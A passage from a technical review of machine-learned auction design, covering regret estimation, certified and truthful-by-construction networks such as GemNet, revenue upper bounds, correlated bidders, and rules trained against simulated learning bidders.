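| RegretNet | 3 × 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| RegretNet | 5 × 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0053 |
| ALGnet | 3 × 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| ALGnet | 5 × 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0052 |
| RegretFormer | 2 × 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0217 |
| RegretFormer | 3 × 10 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's own figures hold up well, probably because its evaluation used 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps from each. RegretFormer's evaluation used a single start. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer appeared to earn 6.18, against 5.54 for RegretNet, but much of that advantage probably depends on bidders not lying when it would benefit them. Together, the items are worth at most 7.5 on average to the bidders who value them most, so revenue of 6.18 leaves the three truthful bidders no more than 0.44 each, and a gain of 0.37 from lying is very large by comparison.

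For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound was 0.0022, so the original estimate of 0.0016 was too low. With five bidders and ten items, the new search took 1.2 hours to reach an estimate that the gradient search needed 217 hours and 1,000 random starts to match. Its results are only lower bounds on the true violation, but they came very close to it in small auctions where You and colleagues could try every misreport on the grid.

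### Certifying a trained network

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Chiang and colleagues (2020) replace the search for a bidder's best misreport with a proof that no better one exists. For a given value profile, they write the problem of finding the best misreport as an integer program, which a solver can solve exactly.

This requires a network made of linear pieces, so sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that also outputs probabilities, replaces the softmax. RegretNet's payment rule isn't piecewise linear either, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the bidder's report. One can either keep the rule and solve the harder, non-convex program that results, or drop it and penalise overcharging during training. Without the rule, truthful bidders may occasionally pay more than they gain.

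Curry and colleagues produced the first certified networks for several auctions, including one with two bidders and two items. Their certificates eliminate the error from a weak search, but sampling is still necessary because each certificate applies to a single value profile, and the violation could be larger at an unchecked profile. The computation needed to solve the integer programs also limits the size of the auction.

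### Auctions that are truthful by construction

Another approach is to use only auction rules that are truthful for any network parameters. Training can then optimize revenue without searching for misreports.

An affine maximiser generalises the second-price auction. It has a list of possible allocations, a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a bonus c(a) for each allocation a. It chooses the allocation that maximises

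Σ wᵢvᵢ(a) + c(a),

where vᵢ(a) is bidder i's reported value for what it gets. Each bidder pays the amount by which its presence lowers the rest of this sum, divided by its own weight. With one item, equal weights of 1 and a bonus of 0.5 for keeping the item, bids of 0.8 and 0.3 lead to a sale to the higher bidder. Without that bidder, the best option would be to keep the item, worth 0.5, so it pays 0.5. The bonus has worked as a reserve price.

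A bidder's payoff is the maximised sum divided by the bidder's weight, minus an amount that does not depend on the bidder's report. A truthful report therefore makes the auctioneer maximise the bidder's own payoff, as in a second-price auction. In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022), training adjusts the weights, the bonuses and the allocations, which may be lotteries. But many truthful auctions are not affine maximisers, so this method cannot learn them, and they may earn more.

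Menus avoid this loss when there is only one bidder. The seller fixes a list of bundles and prices, and the auction gives the bidder whichever option is best according to its report. A false report cannot get the bidder a better option, because the menu stays the same. RochetNet learns the bundles and prices, and with a long enough menu it can approximate any truthful auction for one bidder, including Manelli and Vincent's.

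### GemNet and compatible menus

Menus are harder to use with several bidders. Each menu can depend on the other bidders' reports but not on the bidder's own, so two bidders may choose the same item.

Suppose one item is for sale, and each of two bidders can buy it for 90% of the other's reported value. If they truthfully report values of 0.80 and 0.78, bidder 1 faces a price of 0.702 and bidder 2 a price of 0.72, so both want to buy. If a coin toss decided between them, bidder 1 would have a reason to misreport. Reporting 0.90 would raise bidder 2's price to 0.81, which is more than the item is worth to bidder 2, and bidder 1 would win for certain at the same price of 0.702.

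Raising the menu prices solves the problem. When bidder 2 reports 0.78, it wants to buy unless bidder 1 reports more than about 0.867. Raising bidder 1's price from 0.702 to 0.867 for that report means the two never both want the item. If bidder 1 values the item at 0.80 and bidder 2 values it at 0.78, bidder 2 now gets it for 0.72.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) automates this repair for several items. A network first learns the menus, with a penalty for choices that together allocate an item more than once, which makes such conflicts rare but does not eliminate them. After training, a series of mixed-integer programs changes the prices as little as possible so that, at every point on a grid of values, each bidder prefers some compatible option to all incompatible ones.

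Wang and colleagues extend the guarantee to values between grid points by requiring the preferred option to win by a safety margin. They limit how quickly the network's bundles and prices can change with the reports, and set the margin large enough to cover any change between a grid point and the values around it. They prove that the final auction is exactly truthful for all values. It remains truthful even if the designer was wrong about the distribution of values, although it may then earn less.

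Without shortcuts, the calculation for two bidders and two items involved 10,000 programs that took an average of 9,771 seconds each, or about three years in total. Skipping grid points that had no conflicts, and options that no bidder would want, reduced this to 3,527 programs of about one second each. The number of programs still grows exponentially with the numbers of bidders and items. Wang and colleagues' tests included auctions with eight bidders and two items, and with two bidders and ten items.

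The table compares average revenue when bidders' values for each item are uniform on [0,1] and add up across items.

| Auction | 2 bidders, 2 items | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items | Exactly truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction for each item separately | 0.833 | 2.083 | 1.592 | Yes |
| Learned affine maximiser | 0.863 | 2.277 | 1.632 | Yes |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 2.310 | 1.675 | Yes |
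| RegretNet or RegretFormer, whichever earned more | 0.908 | 2.437 | 1.681 | No |

GemNet earns between 1% and 3% more than the affine maximiser in these cases. Its revenue for two bidders and two items equals the 0.878 that Dütting and colleagues reported for RegretNet, so exact truthfulness did not visibly reduce revenue there. The higher figure of 0.908 is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues, who report a violation of 0.0005 for it, warn that the true violation may be higher. A RegretFormer that earned 0.902 had a violation of 0.022, according to You and colleagues.

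### How much revenue is possible

The revenue of any truthful auction is a lower bound on the optimal revenue. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the revenue of any dominant-strategy truthful auction.

Their method uses duality. A truthful auction must satisfy one constraint for every possible lie, namely that a bidder with values v does not gain by reporting v′. The method puts a non-negative weight λ(v, v′) on each constraint. If the weights balance, meaning that the total weight leaving v equals the probability of v plus the total weight arriving there, all payments cancel from the calculation. What remains is a virtual value for each item,

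Φ(v) = v − (1/f(v)) · Σ λ(v′, v)(v′ − v),

where f(v) is the probability of v and the sum runs over all v′. No truthful auction can earn more than the average revenue from imagining that each item brings in its highest virtual value, or zero if they are all negative.

When one bidder's value v for a single item is uniform on [0,1], putting no weight on the constraints against misreporting makes the virtual value v and the upper bound on revenue 1/2, the bidder's average value. The lowest bound comes from putting weight on the constraints against reporting a slightly lower value. The virtual value is then 2v − 1, and its positive part averages 1/4. The optimal price of 1/2 earns exactly this much revenue.

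With several bidders and items, there are far too many weights to list, so a neural network computes them. The upper limit is valid only if the weights balance exactly, so the network outputs only the proportions in which weight leaves each value, and a system of linear equations then determines the amounts that balance. The limit therefore remains valid even if the network is poorly trained, though it may be higher than necessary, whereas a weak search for misreports makes an auction look better than it is.

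The calculation also rounds every value up to the next point on a grid, which inflates the limit. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues prove that subtracting the rounding from the virtual values still gives a valid limit for the original auction. With 50 levels per value, this correction lowered the limit for two bidders and two items from 0.908 to 0.892. An exact linear program was impractical beyond ten levels.

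Jiang and colleagues put GemNet's revenue in this auction at 0.876, so the optimum lies between 0.876 and 0.892, a gap of 1.8%. For three bidders and two items, the range is 1.079 to 1.120. As a check, they calculated an upper limit of 0.552 for one bidder and two items, where the known optimum is 0.549.

They conclude that RegretNet earns more than any truthful auction could, based on the revenue of 0.908 in the table above. No truthful auction can earn that much, but the original RegretNet result of 0.878 is below the limit for truthful auctions. That limit also doesn't rule out the revenue of 1.111 they report for RegretNet with three bidders and two items.

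Full certificates exist only for uniform values so far. For other distributions, the theorem adds a correction that shrinks as the grid becomes finer but is too large to be useful on coarse grids. For values that follow a beta distribution, Jiang and colleagues therefore report limits only for the rounded problem. The grid also makes large numbers of bidders or items impractical.

### Correlated bidders

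Even the single-item problem is unsolved in general when bidders' values are correlated. Myerson's auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that value is positive. If values are independent and virtual values rise with the bid, a winner that raises its bid still wins. A winner that raises its bid can lose when values are correlated, because its bid is also evidence about its rivals' values.

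Suppose a rival bids 0.6 and bidder 1 raises its bid from 0.65 to 0.70, which increases its own virtual value from 0.3 to 0.4. At the lower bid, the seller expects the rival's value to be uniform on [0, 1], so the rival's virtual value is 2 · 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and bidder 1 wins. At the higher bid, the seller expects it to be uniform on [0, 0.7], so the rival's virtual value is 2 · 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5 and bidder 1 loses. Because raising a bid can turn a win into a loss, the rule cannot be truthful. Finding the best truthful rule, even approximately, is NP-hard.

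Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, start from a version of this untruthful rule that uses marginal profit, a variant of virtual value. They train a very small network to imitate the rule's choice of winner. The reversals are often minor, and a small network tends to smooth them out. A mixed-integer program then checks exactly whether there are any bids at which the network would make a winner lose by bidding more.

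If a check finds cases where raising a winning bid makes the bidder lose, designers can retrain the network from a new starting point or penalise it for those cases. As a last resort, they can raise the winner's price to a level above which that bidder is certain to keep winning. This repair always produces a truthful auction. Myerson's lemma determines the payments from the allocation, so they need no second network. Finally, the method raises each bidder's price wherever that increases expected revenue, which never breaks truthfulness.

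No deterministic truthful auction can earn more than the untruthful rule. In the main comparison, the new auctions earned 0.26% less than this limit on average. The best alternative, a version of RegretNet that Guo and colleagues made exactly truthful with the same checks, earned 2.7% less. They tested 65 distributions, including some from consumer, financial and industrial data. For two distributions built to be difficult, hundreds of hours of retraining did not produce good revenue, but the complete method came close to the limit.

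Unlike a certificate for one value profile, Guo and colleagues' check covers every possible combination of bids, and it does not need GemNet's grid. However, it works only for small networks and simple auctions. The method extends to several identical items if each bidder wants only one, but it offers no equivalent check for different items. Revenue was near-optimal in experiments on the distributions tested, but no theorem guarantees it.

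### Looking inside a trained auction

All of these methods examine an auction's inputs and outputs or restrict its design. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead examined the inside of a trained network, CITransNet, which uses information about the bidders and items as well as the reported values.

For each bidder and item, CITransNet computes 64 internal numbers that are hard to interpret individually. Kong and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a dictionary of 512. To check its accuracy, they fed the reconstructed numbers back into CITransNet and measured how much the allocations and payments changed.

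Next, an automated explainer describes when a feature is active and links it to an economic outcome, such as revenue, welfare or the share of value that a bidder pays. A separate predictor uses the description to predict when the feature will be active in new auctions. Accurate predictions show only a correlation, so Kong and colleagues also multiply the feature by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and rerun the auction. They keep the feature only if the outcome moves steadily in the expected direction.

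They search again for each bidder's best lie at every setting, to see whether the feature also affects incentives. This could help a designer find the part of a network that makes lying profitable, which the average violation does not identify. These tests provide experimental evidence about causes but do not guarantee truthfulness. The measured violations are again lower bounds from a search, and You and colleagues found that the usual search underestimates violations in CITransNet too.

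## Learning the rules while bidders learn too

RegretNet and GemNet search for rules under which bidders have no reason to misreport, which removes the need to predict how bidders behave. A designer can instead drop the requirement that bidders report truthfully, let simulated bidders learn under each candidate rule, and keep the rule with the best result.

### A leader and its followers

Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, problem. The designer commits to a rule θ, which might be a reserve price or the weights of a network that sets prices. The bidders learn under this rule and end up with strategies π. If B(θ) is the distribution of strategies that their learning produces, the designer wants the rule that maximises

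J(θ) = E[G(θ, π)], with π drawn from B(θ),

where G is revenue, welfare or some other goal. The bidders' learning is the inner problem and the search for θ is the outer one.

The designer has to let the bidders adapt before judging a rule. In the uniform first-price example, both bidders bid half their value and the seller earns 0.333. If the seller sets a reserve price of 0.25 and the bidders keep bidding half their value, the item sells only when one of them has a value of at least 0.5, and revenue falls to 0.292. Once the bidders reach the new equilibrium, those with values between 0.25 and 0.5 also take part and every participant bids more than half their value, so revenue rises to 0.375.

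The designer must also keep the rule the same while the bidders learn and when measuring the result. Otherwise, training could again produce schemes such as free rounds followed by expensive ones.

Searching only among truthful auctions may not be enough, even though the revelation principle implies that for any auction, some truthful auction has the same equilibrium outcome. A seller may have reasons to keep a format that isn't truthful. Google, for example, moved to first-price auctions because it considered them more transparent. Such a seller can still choose the reserve price or the number of items, and needs to know how bids will respond. The principle also applies only to equilibrium outcomes, and learning algorithms may not reach an equilibrium, even in a second-price auction.

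### Posted prices

One kind of mechanism is truthful by design, so it can be trained without simulating how bidders learn. In *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020) use PPO to train a policy that visits buyers one at a time, choosing who is next and what price to offer them for each remaining item. The policy receives its reward at the end of the sale. Each buyer gets only one visit, so it can't get a better offer by refusing. Whatever prices the policy learns, a buyer's best strategy is to buy whatever gives it the most value minus price, so the simulator can assume that buyers do this.

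Suppose two buyers each value an item at 1 or 3 with equal probability. The seller offers it to the first buyer for 2 and, if that buyer declines, to the second for free. The item then always goes to a buyer with the highest value, and average welfare is 2.5. If the price is 2 for both buyers, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time and average welfare is 2.25. If the seller gives it to the first buyer for free, average welfare is 2.

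With two identical items and three such buyers, the second price has to depend on the first buyer's decision. The first buyer should again face a price of 2. If it buys, one item is left for two buyers, so the next price should also be 2. If it refuses, there are enough items for both remaining buyers, so the remaining prices should be zero.

Brero and colleagues prove that when values are independent and the goal is welfare or revenue, an optimal program needs only the remaining buyers and items as input. When values are correlated, it may also need a record of who bought what, because each purchase is evidence about the remaining buyers' values.

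In experiments with 20 buyers, five identical items and correlated values, the learned adaptive prices achieved more welfare than the best prices fixed in advance. The published curves average the best three of six training runs, so they overstate what a typical run achieves.

### Buyers that learn which message to send

A seller that posts prices must make its first offer before learning anything about the buyers' current values. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022), each buyer first sends one of two messages, L or H, and the mechanism uses the messages to choose the order in which it visits buyers and the prices it offers them.

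In one example, buyer 1's value is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, while buyer 2's value is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Always giving the item to the buyer with the higher value would produce an average welfare of 0.44. Without messages, the best approach is to offer the item to buyer 2 for 0.2 and, if buyer 2 refuses, to offer it to buyer 1 for free. This achieves an average welfare of 0.38, because one time in ten buyer 2 takes the item when it is worth 1 to buyer 1.

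A mechanism with messages can reach 0.44 if buyers send L when their value is low and H when it is high. If the buyer who gets the first offer refuses it, the other buyer can have the item for free.

| Buyer 1's message | Buyer 2's message | First offer |
|---|---|---|
| L or H | L | Buyer 1, for nothing |
| L | H | Buyer 2, for 0.2 |
| H | H | Buyer 1, for 0.4 |

With a value of 1, buyer 1 expects a payoff of 0.80 from sending H and 0.50 from sending L. With a value of 0.2, it expects 0.10 from either. With a value of 0.4, buyer 2 expects 0.16 from H and nothing from L, and with a value of 0 it expects nothing from either. Honest messages are therefore an equilibrium under these prices. Other prices could make a false message more profitable, so the design of this kind of mechanism does not guarantee truthfulness.

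Each training episode has two phases. The buyers first use multiplicative weights to learn which messages to send under the current rule, until none of them could gain more than 0.05, on a normalised scale, by always sending a different message. The designer receives no reward during this phase. The mechanism then runs once with the learned messages, and the resulting welfare is the reward for PPO. The rule must respond to the same messages in the same way in both phases. Otherwise, buyers could learn to expect one set of prices and then be charged another.

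Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best rule in this training problem is also the designer's best commitment against the simulated learning procedure. The procedure can be any algorithm that learns about the rule only by trying it out for a limited number of steps, even if it doesn't reach an equilibrium. Their theorem does not guarantee that PPO finds the best rule. They also show that updates based only on the final phase can change the rule in ways that lower the designer's payoff, much as the seller above would wrongly reject a reserve of 0.25.

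All 25 training runs reached 0.44 in the example. With six possible values per buyer, the best rule from each run averaged 0.684, compared with 0.650 for the best posted prices. None of these runs reached the maximum of 0.694.

### Differentiating through an equilibrium

PPO has to sample many games to estimate how a change in the rule affects the outcome. If the bidders' response were a smooth function of the rule, the designer could instead calculate the effect from derivatives. Nash equilibria make this difficult because a game may have several, and a small change in payoffs can make one disappear.

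*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses correlated and coarse correlated equilibria instead. Any mixture of two such equilibria is also an equilibrium, so exactly one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random. If players accept a small possible loss, set at 0.01 in the experiments, this equilibrium has a derivative for almost every rule.

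The differentiable equilibrium block is a network trained in advance to predict the maximum-entropy equilibrium from a table of payoffs. A second network proposes the rules of the game. Training adjusts this second network by passing the derivative of the designer's objective back through the block, which stays fixed.

Thoma and colleagues did not test the method on auctions, but they did test it on contracts in which an employer pays two workers according to results it can observe. The learned contracts raised the employer's average payoff by 0.25 when the block predicted the correlated equilibrium, but by only 0.05 when an exact solver computed it. With the exact solver, almost half of the contracts left the employer worse off. The second network had probably learned to exploit the block's errors. For coarse correlated equilibria, switching to the exact solver reduced the gain from 0.33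 to 0.20.

### Auctions with many bidders

A payoff table is impossible with many bidders, since 100 bidders with two possible bids each have about 10³⁰ combinations of bids. But in a large auction, one bidder hardly affects the overall distribution of bids. A mean-field model assumes the limiting case of infinitely many bidders, all using the same strategy. The program then has to track only that strategy and the distribution of values and bids.

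Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, train the shared strategy with 400 steps of mirror descent, which raises the probability of bids that earn well. A small bonus for randomness keeps the probability of every bid above zero. The program then works backwards through the steps to calculate how changing the rule would have affected final revenue. It can save memory by storing only some steps and recomputing the rest.

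In one experiment, a seller has enough items for 80% of the bidders and sells them over four rounds. Each bidder wants one item, and initial values are drawn uniformly from a grid of 100 levels. A network with about 200,000 parameters takes each round's bids and the remaining stock as input, and sets the number of items to sell and the price for each winning bid. The learned rule earned more than a first-price auction and more than rules found by derivative-free optimization. It is not designed to be truthful. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already close to the mean-field prediction.

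Corecco and colleagues prove that revenue with N bidders differs from the mean-field prediction by at most order 1/√N. The amount a bidder could gain by deviating exceeds the mean-field amount by at most the same order. Both bounds require that all bidders use the same strategy and that payments and the number of items sold change smoothly with the distribution of bids. The constant in these bounds can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

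The theorem also requires a condition on unused bids. Suppose there are enough items for 40% of bidders, and each bidder independently bids 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 otherwise. In the infinite model, exactly 40% of bidders bid 0.5, so a bid of 0.4 never wins. In an auction with finitely many bidders, fewer than 40% bid 0.5 about half the time, and a bid of 0.4 then wins a leftover item. Adding more bidders does not remove this difference. The theorem excludes such cases, and the bonus for randomness prevents them.

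To check the mean-field strategy, Corecco and colleagues trained one PPO bidder against 999 bidders that used it. The PPO bidder found no better way to bid. The test used ordinary first-price rules, so it does not show that the strategy is hard to beat under the learned rules.

### From the simulation to the market

The argument that a learned rule will work as well in a real market as in simulation has three premises:

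1. Real bidders will reach the outcome that the simulated bidders reached.
2. The rule cannot lead to any other outcome.
3. Bidders with a different learning algorithm would reach the same outcome.

Better data can make simulated bidders more realistic. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2017) fitted a neural network to advertisers' bids on a large Chinese search engine, then searched for reserve prices that would earn more from the simulated advertisers. But data from past auctions provide little evidence about reserves the search engine never tried, and the method may select those reserves. Most of the predicted gain in the contract experiment disappeared with an exact solver, which shows how much this can matter. A poor model of behaviour can even reverse a comparison between rules, as d'Eon and colleagues found when they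 replaced learned bidders with short-sighted ones. The simulations also give each bidder its true value, but users in a live market may gain by entering a false one.

Some auctions, such as the standard symmetric first-price auction, have a unique Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In others, the design method often selects an outcome for reasons unrelated to how bidders learn. For example, two mean-based learners with the same fixed value settle on one of two pairs of equal bids, but the maximum-entropy rule would choose neither pair, because other equilibria are more random. The mean-field method gives every bidder the same strategy, so it can't find asymmetric equilibria like those that Pieroth and colleagues found in two-stage second-price auctions. A designer could repeat the simulation from many starting points and judge each auction rule by its worst result, but might still miss some outcomes.

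### A reserve price for the wrong algorithm

The best reserve price can depend on which algorithm the bidders use, even if their values stay the same. Suppose a seller runs repeated first-price auctions in many separate markets with two bidders each. Both bidders value the item at $3 in half of the markets and at $10 in the rest, and the seller must set one reserve for all of them. Mean-based learners compete until the price is close to their value. Another type of learner, a simplified version of the Q-learners that return to low bids, settles on the lowest bid the seller allows. If we ignore the size of bid steps and assume that bidders still buy when the reserve equals their value, average revenue per auction is as follows.

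| Reserve price | Mean-based learners | Learners that settle on the lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6.50 | $0 |
| $3 | $6.50 | $3.00 |
| $10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A seller who trained against the low bidders would choose a reserve of $10. With mean-based learners, this reserve loses $1.50 per auction, or 23%, because half of the markets stop trading. A seller who trained against mean-based learners would have no reason to prefer $3 to $0, since both earn $6.50, but low bidders pay nothing if the reserve stays at $0. Training against both types helps only if the seller knows how common each one is, because a reserve of $3 is better than $10 only when more than four sevenths of the markets have mean-based learners.

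Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar dependence in a simulated shopping platform, where two sellers set prices by Q-learning and the platform chose which sellers to show customers. On average, learned display rules gave customers 8.4% more surplus (the value of their purchases beyond the price) than the best fixed price cap. A simple hand-designed rule did better than this average, although some learned rules beat it. When the sellers' costs were low, the same pair of prices was an equilibrium under both the hand-designed rule and one of the best learned rules. The Q-learners reached that pair in all 25 tests of the learned rule, but in only 20 of 25 tests of the hand-designed rule. The learned rule's advantage therefore came from how it guided Q-learning, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether other algorithms would respond in the same way.

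One recommendation is to test learned rules against other kinds of behaviour, monitor them in use and retrain them when bidders change. But bidders may realise that retraining lets their current bids influence future rules. A patient bidder could then bid low now to get a lower reserve price in later auctions, a strategy the original simulation did not allow for.

The outcome of sequential posted prices depends much less on the bidders' learning algorithm. A buyer with value 0.8 who sees a price of 0.5 gains 0.3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so even a simple learner can learn the right choice from its own payoffs. This holds only if refusing today does not lower the buyer's future prices. In the example with messages, the seller would give up 0.06 of the possible 0.44 in welfare by using posted prices.
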